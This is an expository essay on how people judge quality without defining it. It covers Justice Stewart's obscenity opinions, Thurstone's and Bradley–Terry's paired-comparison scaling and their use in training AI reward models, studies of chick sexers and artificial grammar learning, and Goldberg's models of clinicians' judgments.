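# Judging quality without defining it, and building objectives from such judgments

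## Recognizing quality without a definition, and turning comparisons into scores

People can often say which of two essays, wines or proofs is better without being able to say why. They are applying a tacit standard, which is one they use but cannot fully state. Examiners, critics and prize committees regularly rely on such standards, and engineers now train AI systems on people's choices when nobody can write down the goal.

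In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the US Supreme Court reversed the Ohio conviction of Nico Jacobellis, a cinema manager in Cleveland Heights, for showing Louis Malle's film *Les Amants*, which the state considered obscene. The justices could not agree on the reason for reversing it, and no opinion won the support of more than two of them. Justice Potter Stewart wrote a short opinion, which UMKC's law-school teaching page *Regulation of Obscenity* reprints. He thought that the Constitution let governments punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the phrase further, saying that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". He then wrote, "But I know it when I see it", and concluded that the film was not hard-core pornography.

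Stewart claimed only that he could recognize hard-core pornography, not obscenity in general or artistic merit, and he gave a verdict on one film. But because he didn't list the elements of hard-core pornography, a colleague who disagreed could not go through the film and argue that one of them was present. He could only offer his own verdict. A cinema manager deciding whether to book the next French film is even worse off, because he has to guess what Stewart would see in it.

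A further difficulty is that nobody reading the opinion can tell whether Stewart responded to the thing he meant to recognize or to something that usually goes with its absence, such as a respected director. The latter is a surface correlate, a feature that often accompanies the quality in question but is not what the judge is supposed to assess. In writing, the usual ones are length, polish and confidence. In *Aesthetic Judging*, Chad Oldfather (2018) concedes this difficulty for judges both in court and in figure skating. He argues that both work from criteria that words cannot fully capture, which leaves them open to the suspicion that bias or politics determines their decisions. His institutional remedy is long training in shared norms, together with procedures that keep improper considerations out. In an account that UMKC excerpts, the Court's clerks made light of Stewart's phrase, calling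 it out in the dark while the justices watched films from obscenity appeals.

### Not yet in words, or not possible in words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi stated the idea in general terms in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): we can know more than we can tell. For example, most people can pick out a face they know from a huge crowd, but few can explain how they do it. Polanyi noted that police had begun to give witnesses a collection of pictured noses, mouths and other features, from which they could assemble a fair likeness. With the right tool, then, witnesses could communicate much of what they couldn't put into words. Polanyi replied that they had still known more than they could tell before they had the tool, and that they couldn't explain how they matched a remembered nose to a pictured one.

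"Cannot define" can therefore mean either that nobody has yet put the standard into words or that no words would capture it. Stewart left both possibilities open when he said that he would not attempt a definition "today" and that perhaps he could never succeed.

Two years later, Stewart did describe the material he had left undefined in 1964. In *Ginzburg v. United States*, the Court upheld a five-year prison sentence for Ralph Ginzburg, who had sent a magazine, a pamphlet and a book through the mail. Stewart dissented, and in a footnote he gave a description borrowed from the government's brief. It lists photographs and films that graphically depict sexual acts, comic strips that do the same, and pamphlets that make no attempt at character or situation. So at least part of the standard could be written down. But the description also requires that the pictures have "no pretense of artistic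 value", and a reader applying that clause still has to recognize artistic pretension without a definition.

The Court's later attempts to define obscenity met the same difficulty. In *Miller v. California* (1973), a majority agreed on a test in several parts, one of which asks whether a work, taken as a whole, lacks serious value. Stewart was not persuaded that such formulas had worked. He joined Brennan's dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, decided the same day, in which Brennan described the area as "resistant to the formulation of stable and manageable standards". Even with separate criteria, judges still needed tacit judgment to apply each one, such as deciding what counts as serious value.

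Oldfather defends the stronger reading for skating and gymnastics. The rules of those sports use terms like "flow", "form" and "artistry", which he thinks are unavoidably vague because no wording could hold the necessary detail. In his view, judges fill the gap with a standard they absorb by watching hundreds or thousands of performances alongside more experienced judges. He may be right, but he supports this with argument rather than measurement. Rule-writers' failure to find the words does not show that none exist (Stewart found some in two years, with help). One can partly test the claim by writing the best available description and counting how many of a judge's verdicts it reproduces. The verdicts it fails to reproduce may reflect tacit knowledge or just noise in the judge, and separating the two requires a way to measure noise.

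### Thurstone's scale

Judges can apply a standard to pairs of items without defining it. In a paired comparison, a judge says which of two items is better, without giving a score or a reason. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone showed how to build a numerical scale from such choices alone.

He began with the observation that people are not steady. Show someone the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions, and he will not always prefer the same one. Thurstone concluded that the excellence a judge perceives in a sample fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value. On each occasion the judge picks whichever sample looks better at that moment. If the samples are far apart in typical excellence, the fluctuations rarely reverse the order, and one sample wins nearly every time. If they are close, the order flips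 often. The proportion of wins is thus a measure of distance. In symbols,

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of the two samples, and σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each sample's perceived excellence fluctuates. x₁₂ is the win proportion converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. A sample that wins half the time gets 0, one that wins 84% of the time gets about 1, and one that wins 98% of the time gets about 2. The correlation r measures whether the two fluctuations tend to rise and fall together.

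Thurstone did not test in 1927 whether people compare more reliably than they rate, and one feature of his theory counts against it, since every comparison contains two errors of perception and a single rating contains only one. But his equation does show when comparing should be more reliable. Suppose a teacher marks one essay on a cheerful Monday and another on a gloomy Friday. Monday's mood raises only the first mark, so the gap between the marks is off by that amount. If she reads both essays on Monday, her mood raises her impression of both and cancels out of the comparison. This shared error makes r positive. With σ₁ and σ₂ both equal to 1, the noise in the difference is 1.41 when r is 0 and only 0.63 when r is 0.8. When comparing, she also doesn't need to remember what she meant by "seven out of ten" last week.

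Thurstone also saw an opposite effect, in which an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse than it otherwise would. This contrast makes r negative. He expected the effect to be slight for complicated things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and he set r to zero for these. That simplified the arithmetic, but it also assumed away the benefit of a shared mood. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect comparisons to be steadier than ratings under some conditions, but whether they are steadier in a given case has to be tested by experiment.

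The method was soon applied to subjects other than handwriting. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), Thurstone gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 possible pairs of nineteen offences and asked them to underline the more serious offence in each. Students who thought a pair equal had to guess. From the proportions he calculated a scale position and a fluctuation for each offence, then checked whether those numbers reproduced the votes. Seduction, for instance, had a scale position of 2.273 and a fluctuation of 0.438, and forgery had a position of 1.562 and a fluctuation of 0.613. The gap between them is 0.711 and the noise in the difference (with r at zero) is about 0.75. Their ratio, 0.94, corresponds to 83% of students calling seduction worse, and the actual figure was 82%. Some other predictions were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few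 by 8 or 9.

In one of the misses, 56% of students called homicide worse than rape when they compared the two directly, but rape ranked above homicide once Thurstone included the comparisons with all the other offences. He tentatively attributed this to unreliable data. It might also mean that the students were not using a single scale of seriousness.

The procedure yields a number whether or not the students think the question makes sense, because they are told to underline one of each pair and have no way to record an objection. *Seriousness of Crimes*, a later survey that cites Thurstone, reports that 80 of the 158 court judges who received its questionnaire returned it, and another 13 sent letters explaining why they could not answer. Many felt unable or unwilling to compare crimes without the facts of the individual case.

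### The Bradley–Terry formula

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model of the same kind. The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a score such that the difference between two scores predicts how often one item beats the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

The model predicts a 50% win rate for items with equal scores, 73% for an item that scores 1 point higher than its rival, and 88% for one that scores 2 points higher. Only the differences matter, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions. To fit the model, a statistician collects comparisons and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

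The model's predictions can be wrong. Suppose A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%. The score gap in each pair is then 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and A should beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If C usually beats A instead, no set of scores can fit all three results, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

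The same win rate can correspond to different gaps in quality. In a worked example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B 71% of the time, although one gap is 50% larger than the other. The specimens differ in ambiguity, and the larger gap is between the more ambiguous pair. Thurstone's full equation can represent this because it has a separate σ for every item. The Bradley–Terry formula has only the scores, so it would give two equal gaps.

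AI engineers now use the Bradley–Terry formula daily to train reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score new outputs. People see two replies to the same request and choose one. The reward model assigns each reply a number, the formula turns the difference into a predicted probability of the choice they made, and training adjusts the model to raise that probability. Engineers can then train another system to raise its score, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The system's goal is a comparison-based objective, meaning one inferred from paired comparisons instead of written down. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on these methods, Nathan Lambert points out that the score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the psychology of the person choosing and the screen on which they made the choice.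 The formula doesn't separate these influences, so the same scores would fit whether people chose longer replies because they were more helpful or simply because they were longer.

### Consistency, agreement and validity

A verdict given without reasons can't be checked by examining the reasoning, so it has to be checked for consistency, agreement and validity. Consistency is how often a judge gives the same verdict when shown the same item again. Agreement is how often different judges give the same verdict on the same item. Validity is how well verdicts measure what they are supposed to measure.

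Thurstone first derived his law for a single observer who judges each pair many times, so the win proportion measures that observer's consistency. The students judged each pair only once, so he applied the same arithmetic to proportions that measured agreement among them. He admitted that substituting many people for one was a weak point in the argument, since it assumes that the students' opinions of each offence cluster around a common middle.

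Judges can agree without their judgments being valid. Suppose five teachers judge ten pairs of essays, and in each pair one essay is better argued. Without realizing it, every teacher picks the longer essay. They agree on all ten pairs, and each would give the same answers if they repeated the exercise next month. But the longer essay is better argued in only six of the pairs, so the teachers are right 60% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for tossing a coin.

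High agreement rules out hardly anything, but disagreement limits how accurate the judges can be. If two teachers choose differently between the same two essays, and one essay really is better, exactly one teacher is right. Suppose they agree on 70% of pairs. Even if they are right on all of those, they average 50% on the other 30%, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. The same reasoning applies to one teacher who reverses herself on 30% of pairs. Low agreement therefore rules out high validity, provided that there is a right answer to find.

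Thurstone warned that a group's view of the relative seriousness of offences might be "quite wrong" by objective standards, and said that he was measuring only seriousness as judged. The students had placed all four sex offences on the list above every property offence. That result describes the judgments of 266 students in Chicago in the 1920s, whatever harm the offences did. Looking back on his work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called the unit of his scale "frankly subjective". He still valued the checks of internal consistency that came with it, although a scale can pass all of them and measure the wrong thing.

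Testing the validity of judgments requires something outside them to check against. This is easy for some of Thurstone's materials, such as cylinders that people compare by weight, because a balance can show which is heavier. No such instrument exists for handwriting or the merit of a film, so researchers use a substitute, such as the opinion of more experienced judges or the later success of the work. The substitute may also correlate with surface features.

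### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

The usual response to unreliable judges is to use more of them, which works very well against errors that are independent between judges but does nothing about errors they all share.

Suppose that an essay deserves 60 marks and that each examiner's mark is off by a random amount, typically about 10 in either direction. If the examiners' errors are independent, they partly cancel when the marks are averaged. The typical error of the average is 10 divided by the square root of the number of examiners, which is 5 marks with four examiners, 2 with twenty-five, and 1 with a hundred. Now suppose that the essay is long and that every examiner also unwittingly adds 5 marks for length. Averaging doesn't reduce this error, because it is in the same direction for every examiner. The average of a hundred examiners will be near 65, and adding more examiners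 will tend to bring it closer to 65 rather than to 60.

When judges vote on pairs, adding more judges can make the result less accurate. If each judge independently has a 60% chance of picking the better item, a majority of twenty-five judges picks it about 85% of the time. But if the worse essay in a pair is longer, and its length lowers each judge's chance of choosing correctly to 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. Adding judges makes the group more certain of its answer in both cases, even though that answer is usually wrong in the second.

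The model's fit would not reveal the error either. When Thurstone extended his law from one judge to many, he assumed that the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a sample. An analyst might notice such a split because it would distort the proportions. But if everyone shared the same prejudice, the proportions would stay orderly, and the analyst would get a scale that mixed quality with prejudice.

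Pairs in which the standard and a surface correlate favor different items can show which one a judge is following. Examples are a short essay with a better argument paired with a long one with a worse argument, or a correct answer in a hesitant voice paired with a confident mistake. When better essays are also longer, a judge of argument and a judge of length give the same verdicts, and collecting more of those verdicts won't show which judge is at work. For chick sexers, wine tasters and people voting on chatbots, we therefore have to ask how often they repeat their own judgments and how often they agree with each other, and then the harder question of whether their judgments captured the standard or a surface correlate.

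## Chick sexers, who learn from examples what they do not explain

Egg producers want to separate female chicks from males soon after hatching, because males eat feed but never lay eggs. A rooster's comb takes about a month to appear. In a day-old chick, the visible difference is a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, inside the opening under the tail. Nobody knew how to tell a chick's sex from the bead until specialists in Japan worked out a method in the late 1920s. A Japanese delegation demonstrated the method to hatcheries from Washington State in 1934, and schools for chick sexers opened the same year in Washington and in Petaluma, California.

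*Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) describes Heimer Carlson, who attended the first class at Petaluma and sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. He held each bird in one hand, emptied its bowel, pressed the opening apart with his thumbs and a forefinger, and looked at the bead for about half a second under a magnifier and a 200-watt bulb. Sexers have to decide quickly because the procedure puts the chick at risk. Professionals sex about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

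Unlike the merit of a film, the sex of a chick is a checkable fact. Trainees sexed live birds and experts checked their answers. Working sexers passed a doubtful bird around, and if they still disagreed, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs. Psychologists think such quick, definite feedback is one of the conditions for trusting intuition.

The five professionals whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed said it took two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. These are their own estimates, but hatcheries kept careful records of accuracy because pay depended on it. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. A sexer who was right 98% of the time would have earned $2.80 per thousand chicks, and one who was right 99.4% of the time would have earned $7.84. Below about 97%,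 he would have owed the hatchery money. Some sexers hid possible mistakes by calling doubtful birds male, presumably because nobody would raise the males and discover the errors, so the records may slightly overstate their accuracy.

### A rule from one sexer's markings

Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to tell males from females in a published figure of 18 chick beads, but he couldn't, and neither could nearly all the other psychologists he asked. He and Shiffrar gave Carlson a copy and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the male beads were convex and the female beads were flat or concave. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

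The sexers could partly explain their judgments. They said they looked for the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram of the difference during training. They talked about learning a large number of "types". One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were over a thousand.

To test how much of the skill the rule captured, Biederman and Shiffrar recruited 36 students and faculty members who knew nothing about chick sexing. The recruits sorted the 18 pictures without feedback, knowing that half were male. Those at the University of California at Santa Cruz then spent about a minute reading instructions on how to find two large lobes near the bottom of each picture and then the swelling between or just above the ends of the lobes. A round, full swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant the chick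 was male, while one that was flat, or pointed like an upside-down pine tree, meant it was female. They then sorted the pictures again in a new order. A group at the State University of New York at Buffalo also sorted them twice, but without the instructions. Five professionals, who averaged 24 years in the job, also sorted the pictures.

The instructed novices improved from 60.5% to 84% correct. The uninstructed group fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so seeing the pictures a second time did not help by itself. The professionals scored 72%.

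The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the scores. Biederman and Shiffrar calculated the share of each group that classified each picture correctly, then correlated the novices' shares with the professionals' across the 18 pictures. The correlation was .21 before instruction and .82 afterwards. After instruction, the novices missed largely the same pictures as the professionals, whereas they would probably have missed different ones if they had improved by some method of their own. The professionals' scores were noisy, since a random split of the five gave two groups that correlated at only .57. By the usual statistical correction for this noise, even a perfect guide to what sexers find difficult would correlate with these five at only about .85. With just 18 pictures none of these figures is precise, but the rule seems to account for most of what the professionals were doing with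 the pictures.

Biederman and Shiffrar think that the novices beat chance on their first attempt by relying on a surface correlate, taking a prominent bead as a sign of a male. Male beads are usually larger, but not always, and the novices tended to misjudge males with small beads and females with large concave ones. In the uninstructed group, these judgments were consistent, with scores for individual pictures correlating at .87 between the first and second attempts, although the group's accuracy was barely above chance.

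### What the pictures left out

The researchers found the rule by studying the same 18 pictures they then used to test it, so it may do worse on other pictures, although Carlson's approval and the sexers' own words "round" and "pointy" give it some independent support. They also did not assign people to the two groups at random, since one group was in California and the other in New York. That matters less, because the groups performed about equally at the start and differed so much afterward.

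The pictures came from T. H. Canfield, who published them in 1940 and 1941 to illustrate rare and difficult types, so the scores do not show that a minute's reading beats 24 years of practice. In his sample of 10,000 chicks, the two most common types made up 64% of the males and 57% of the females, and the professionals never misclassified pictures of these types. Weighting each picture by how often its type occurs raises the professionals' score to 84.1%, the instructed novices' to 89.8% and the untrained novices' to 65.3%.

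The professionals are still well short of 98% after this adjustment. Biederman and Shiffrar guess that the rest of the gap comes from using still pictures. A sexer holding a puzzling chick can press and release the bead and watch its shape change, which he can't do with a photograph. In one picture of a female, the angle made a concave bead look convex, and all five professionals called the chick male.

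The instructed novices never had to open up a live chick in half a second without injuring it, and the researchers thought it highly unlikely that the novices could have matched the professionals on the job. At the 1960s rates, even a sexer with 89.8% accuracy would have owed the hatchery $26.72 for every thousand chicks.

Trainees spend much of the time it takes to get from a beginner's 95% accuracy to an expert's 99% learning rare types, in which the shape of the bead is hard to make out. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that sexers recognize these by matching them to particular birds they have seen, using features that help only with that type. If so, there may be no short rule for sexing the last few percent of chicks. They proposed an album of rare types with the telling features marked. It might save trainees years of waiting for each type to turn up, but they didn't test it.

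### Why experts feel that they just see it

Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that chick sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. He quotes one who said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel". Horsey doesn't find this mysterious, since most people can't explain how they recognize a chair or a tiger either.

Such a claim may mean that the expert responds to the whole appearance, which has no separable parts to report, or that he uses particular features without being aware of them. Horsey prefers the second explanation, and his best evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked people "Is it a flower?" and then showed them the word "rows", they often said yes. They must have been turning letters into sounds without noticing, even though fluent readers feel that they take in a word at a glance. The feeling of seeing something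 all at once is therefore poor evidence of how one sees it. Horsey is arguing by analogy, as nobody has run an equivalent experiment on chick sexers, but the match between the novices' errors and the professionals' also supports his explanation.

His account also explains why people who had farmed poultry for millennia never picked up the skill. Horsey proposes that unconscious learning works only on what a person is attending to, and nothing draws an untrained person's attention to the outline of a pinhead-sized bump. Training directs attention to it, and repetition then makes the judgment fast and automatic. This fits the effect of the instruction sheet, where people read where to look before they read what to look for. It fits less well with what the professionals remembered. Horsey describes teachers pointing out the diagnostic features, while the sexers mostly recalled handling live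 birds and having an expert check their work. Correction alone might eventually lead someone to the right feature, but slowly.

Experienced birdwatchers identify a bird too distant to show its markings by its overall look, which they call its "jizz". They generally want confirmation before they trust that judgment. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a faraway wader with a jizz none of them recognized. When it finally landed nearby, it turned out to be a very common bird that had lost its tail.

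### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

Comparing professionals with novices can't show how the professionals learned, because nobody randomly assigned them to decades of chick sexing. Shen, Mack and Palmeri (2014), in *Studying real-world perceptual expertise*, make this point about studies of existing experts in general. Experimenters who want to establish causes train people on artificial materials, where they control everything the learner sees.

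The psychologist Arthur Reber had done something like this in a 1967 experiment, which Shanks and St. John describe and criticize in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (1994). He made up strings of letters with a finite-state grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows that each carry a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish and writing down the letters gives a grammatical string. One such diagram can produce both MVT and VXVRXR. Participants memorized a set of grammatical strings and then judged whether new strings obeyed the same rules. They classified 79% of 44 strings correctly, significantly better than chance, but couldn't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had absorbed abstract rules without being aware of them, and he called this implicit learning.

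Shanks and St. John accept the result but dispute the conclusion. They argue that an experimenter who asks for the rules may be asking about something the participants never learned. Someone who has noticed only that strings tend to begin with MT or VX will classify many strings correctly but be unable to state the grammar. They also argue that an open question is a weak test of what people know, because people regularly recognize things they failed to recall.

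The experiments they review support both points. In one, reported in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) gave trained participants two kinds of faulty string. Some contained pairs of letters that the grammar never produces, and others contained only legal pairs in an illegal order. On a scale where zero means guessing, participants scored 22 at spotting the illegal pairs and only 7 at spotting the illegal orders, as one would expect if they had mostly learned pairs. They could also recognize the pairs when asked directly. Of the 25 they had seen in training, they judged only three less familiar than any new pair.

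Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that people's judgments about isolated parts of strings could account for how they classified whole strings. They showed participants the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next, which drew out more knowledge than asking for a free description. Carlson's case looks similar. Biederman and Shiffrar got the rule by having him mark pictures, and might have got much less by asking him to define a male.

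Learning letter pairs can't explain every result. In another experiment that Shanks and St. John discuss, people studied letter strings and then judged sequences of musical tones built on the same grammar. Studying the letters improved their performance by about 5%, even though knowing letter pairs could not have helped them with tones. Shanks and St. John concede that these people had learned something abstract. They suspect it was simple enough for people to report, such as that the first two symbols are never the same, but they offer no test of this.

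Shanks and St. John also grant that people can do more than they can explain. In one study, experimenters periodically stopped the learners and had them instruct an imaginary partner in how to pick out grammatical strings. Real people who then worked from those instructions did worse than the learners. Shanks and St. John blame the open-ended question. They may be right, but anyone who hopes to write down a standard has to work with the instructions people give, and these left something out. Engineers now attempt the same exercise by machine, searching for written criteria that reproduce people's choices. It may be impossible to settle whether the missing part was ever conscious. Reber (2013), who shares a surname with the original experimenter, says the long controversy arose because psychologists define implicit learning by an absence of awareness, which nobody can prove.

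### Diagnosis by resemblance

If sexers handle rare chicks by remembering particular birds, doctors who diagnose by eye might do something similar. Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991) tested this in three experiments in which medical residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders. An earlier case that looked similar helped them more than an earlier case of the same disease that looked different. If the earlier case had merely brought the disease to mind, both should have helped equally. The effect was still there after two weeks. It also made no difference whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several alternatives before choosing, so careful reasoning didn't remove the earlier case's influence.

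Recognizing similarity to a specific earlier case is only part of the skill. Norman and Brooks estimate that it accounts for about 30% of diagnosis in studies of this kind. Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that medical students who had not begun clinical work did better when they relied on similarity, while residents did better when they reasoned analytically.

Judging a new case by its resemblance to old ones can also mislead. In a study of 100 slides of common skin disorders, accuracy rose from 21% for medical students to 87% for dermatologists, but the experts still made mistakes on slides that residents found relatively easy. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) thought this pattern counted against equating expertise with mastery of complex rules and was consistent with experts confusing a new case with a similar old one. A written rule doesn't remove the problem, because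 people also learn what its words mean from examples. Allen, Brooks and colleagues (1988), in *Effect of prior examples on rule-based diagnostic performance*, found that the particular examples used to teach diagnostic rules substantially biased the accuracy of later diagnoses. A trainee sexer who has seen only very round males may likewise hesitate over a slightly round one.

But examples can pass on a skill even when nobody supplies a rule. In *Utility of Non-rule-based Visual Matching as a Strategy*, medical students and lay volunteers used software that let them identify skin lesions by visual matching. They got 98% of their diagnoses right, against 33% for a control group without the software. The test had only 12 images, all of common lesions, so it was much easier than diagnosis in a clinic. Even so, the study is the closest this literature comes to testing the album that Biederman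 and Shiffrar wanted for rare chicks.

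## Clinicians and the formulas that imitate them

A trainee chick sexer soon finds out whether he was right, but a psychologist who decides that a patient is psychotic, or that a prisoner will break parole, may wait months for an answer or never get one. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether such professionals predict better than a formula. He called a prediction clinical if a person weighs the facts in his head, and statistical if a fixed rule combines them, such as an equation or a table of how similar cases turned out. Both methods can use the same facts, including the clinician's own observations, so Meehl was comparing ways of combining them.

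Meehl found about twenty studies that compared clinicians' predictions with a formula's. By his count, the formula did as well or better in all but one. Later reviewers found a statistical error in that study and called it a tie. The clinicians always had the facts used in the formula, and in several studies they had more. Many of the formulas were not the best that a statistician could have made from the data.

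*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, all on human health and behavior, and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Formulas also cost much less to use.

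### Twenty-nine clinicians and their copies

To build a formula of this kind, a statistician needs a record of how past cases turned out, and often nobody has one. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who judges from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. The psychologist only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own ratings and using it in his place, a method now called judgmental bootstrapping.

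A formula that picks up a psychologist's usual way of weighing the facts might predict better than he does, even though everything in it comes from him. People get bored, tired and distracted, and rate the same case differently on different days, while a formula always gives the same case the same rating.

Testing this required cases with known answers. Goldberg used data that Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic, in roughly equal numbers. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true-or-false questionnaire that produced a profile of 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some much more experienced than others, sorted the profiles into 11 steps from least to most psychotic. Meehl had picked a task that should have suited them, since clinicians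 believed that the meaning of one MMPI score depended on the others, in which case simply adding up the scores would work badly.

For each clinician, Goldberg then fitted a linear model, which multiplies each of the 11 scores by a weight and adds up the results. He chose the weights that best reproduced that clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then measured the validity of the clinician's ratings and the model's ratings by correlating each with the diagnoses. A correlation of 0 would mean that the ratings were useless, and a higher correlation means that they better separated psychotic patients from neurotic ones.

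The model scored higher than the clinician it copied in 25 of the 29 comparisons (86%). The gains were small. The average clinician scored .28 and the average model .31, and no model scored more than .07 above its clinician. But none scored more than .01 below, so replacing a clinician with the model carried little risk.

A model might have an unfair advantage on the cases used to fit it, so Goldberg also tested the models on new cases. When he fitted each model to half the profiles and tested it on the other half, the models still beat the clinicians 86% of the time. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the profiles, about 86 patients, and tested them on the rest, they did so 72% of the time.

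All 29 clinicians rated the same patients, so the models' 25 wins are much weaker evidence than 25 separate experiments. Still, the finding didn't depend on a few poor judges. The best clinician scored .39, and the best model scored .43. The best possible linear formula, which Goldberg could find only by using the diagnoses, scored .46.

A linear model that predicts a clinician's ratings need not describe how he thinks. In an earlier experiment that Goldberg recounts, Yntema and Torgerson (1961) trained people to judge objects by size, shape and color, using a rule deliberately made too complicated for a weighted sum. After much practice, one person's judgments correlated at .84 with the right answers, while a linear model of those judgments correlated at .89. The model used the wrong kind of rule, but it approximated the right one closely, and the person's lapses caused more error than the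 approximation did.

### The lens model equation

Whether a model will beat the judge it imitates depends on how inconsistent the judge is and how much he knows that the model can't represent. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had compared judging to seeing through a lens, because a judge sees only cues to the thing he wants to know. In 1964 Kenneth Hammond and colleagues expressed this idea as an equation, which Ledyard Tucker put into the form that Goldberg used.

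To apply it, a statistician fits two linear models to the same cues, one that predicts the actual outcomes and one that predicts the judge's ratings. Then

judge's validity = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the model fitted to them. It measures how well any weighted sum of the cues can predict what happens.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the model fitted to them. It measures how closely the judge behaves like a weighted sum.
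- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high when the judge weighs the cues in roughly the way that the outcomes warrant.
- C is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning the part of the outcomes that the first model misses and the part of the judge's ratings that the second model misses.

The two square roots measure how large the leftovers are. If a judge followed his weighted sum exactly, Rₛ would be 1, the second square root would be 0, and his validity would be G·Rₑ, which is the validity of the model that replaces him.

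An invented judge has G = .7, Rₑ = .6, Rₛ = .8 and C = .05. The first term is .7 × .6 × .8 = .336. The square roots are .8 and .6, so the second term is .05 × .8 × .6 = .024, and the judge's validity is .36. His model's validity is higher, at .7 × .6 = .42. If C were .3 and the other values stayed the same, the second term would be .144 and the judge's validity would be .48, higher than his model's. The two validities are equal when C is .175.

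C therefore measures whether the part of the judgments that the model leaves out helps predict the outcomes. That part reflects the judge's moods and lapses, but also any knowledge that a weighted sum of the listed cues can't express. Such knowledge should correlate with the part of the outcomes that a weighted sum also misses, but there is no reason to expect moods and lapses to. So when the outcomes are known, C can help to separate tacit knowledge from noise.

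A judge with a low C may still have tacit knowledge. A clinician may be unable to say how heavily he counts each MMPI score, but the regression can estimate those weights from his ratings. If the weights are good, they raise G rather than C. A low Rₛ can mean either that the judge is inconsistent or that he consistently applies a complicated rule that a weighted sum fits badly. Researchers often call Rₛ "consistency", but measuring consistency directly requires showing the judge the same cases twice.

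For Goldberg's typical clinician, G was .68, Rₑ .46, Rₛ .77 and C .08. Departing from the weighted sum cut the first term from .31 to .24, a loss of .07, and the clinician's other knowledge added back slightly less than .05. The model therefore won by a narrow margin, though people often cite the result as a triumph of formulas.

In one of the seven samples, which had 181 patients, the clinicians outperformed their models, averaging .20 against .13. C was .19, and about half of the clinicians' validity came from knowledge that the models left out. In another sample, of 42 patients, C was −.16 and the models outperformed the clinicians by .10. Results from samples this small can vary widely by chance, so neither provides much evidence about clinicians in general.

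Averaging ratings across judges also reduces the effect of their inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, the result scored .35, better than the typical model. A model fitted to the average scored only .33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the individual noise, so the model had little left to remove, and it lost any useful knowledge the clinicians shared that a weighted sum couldn't capture. But averaging requires 29 psychologists to read every profile, which is unnecessary once a model has been fitted.

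### How much the leftovers are worth

Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected the terms of this equation from 78 papers, covering 259 judging tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The 2008 journal version, which has the same title, covers 249 tasks.) The average validity was .55 for judges and .64 for their models. The average C was .05.

That average probably understates what people know. Many of the papers gave no value for C, and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero. They considered this reasonable because the experimenter in a typical laboratory task invents two or three cues, computes the outcome as a weighted sum and adds random noise. The noise is pure chance, so no judge could know anything about it. But with C at zero, the equation also guarantees that the model will beat any judge with some validity who departs from his weighted sum, so the model's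 win in such a task is partly a consequence of the design.

C was higher when judges had more knowledge or information to draw on. It averaged .17 for experts and .03 for novices. It averaged .13 when judges had to find or infer the cues themselves, for instance from a conversation, and .03 when the experimenter gave them the values. Karelaia and Hogarth take the second difference to mean that judges were using information the investigators had left out of their models.

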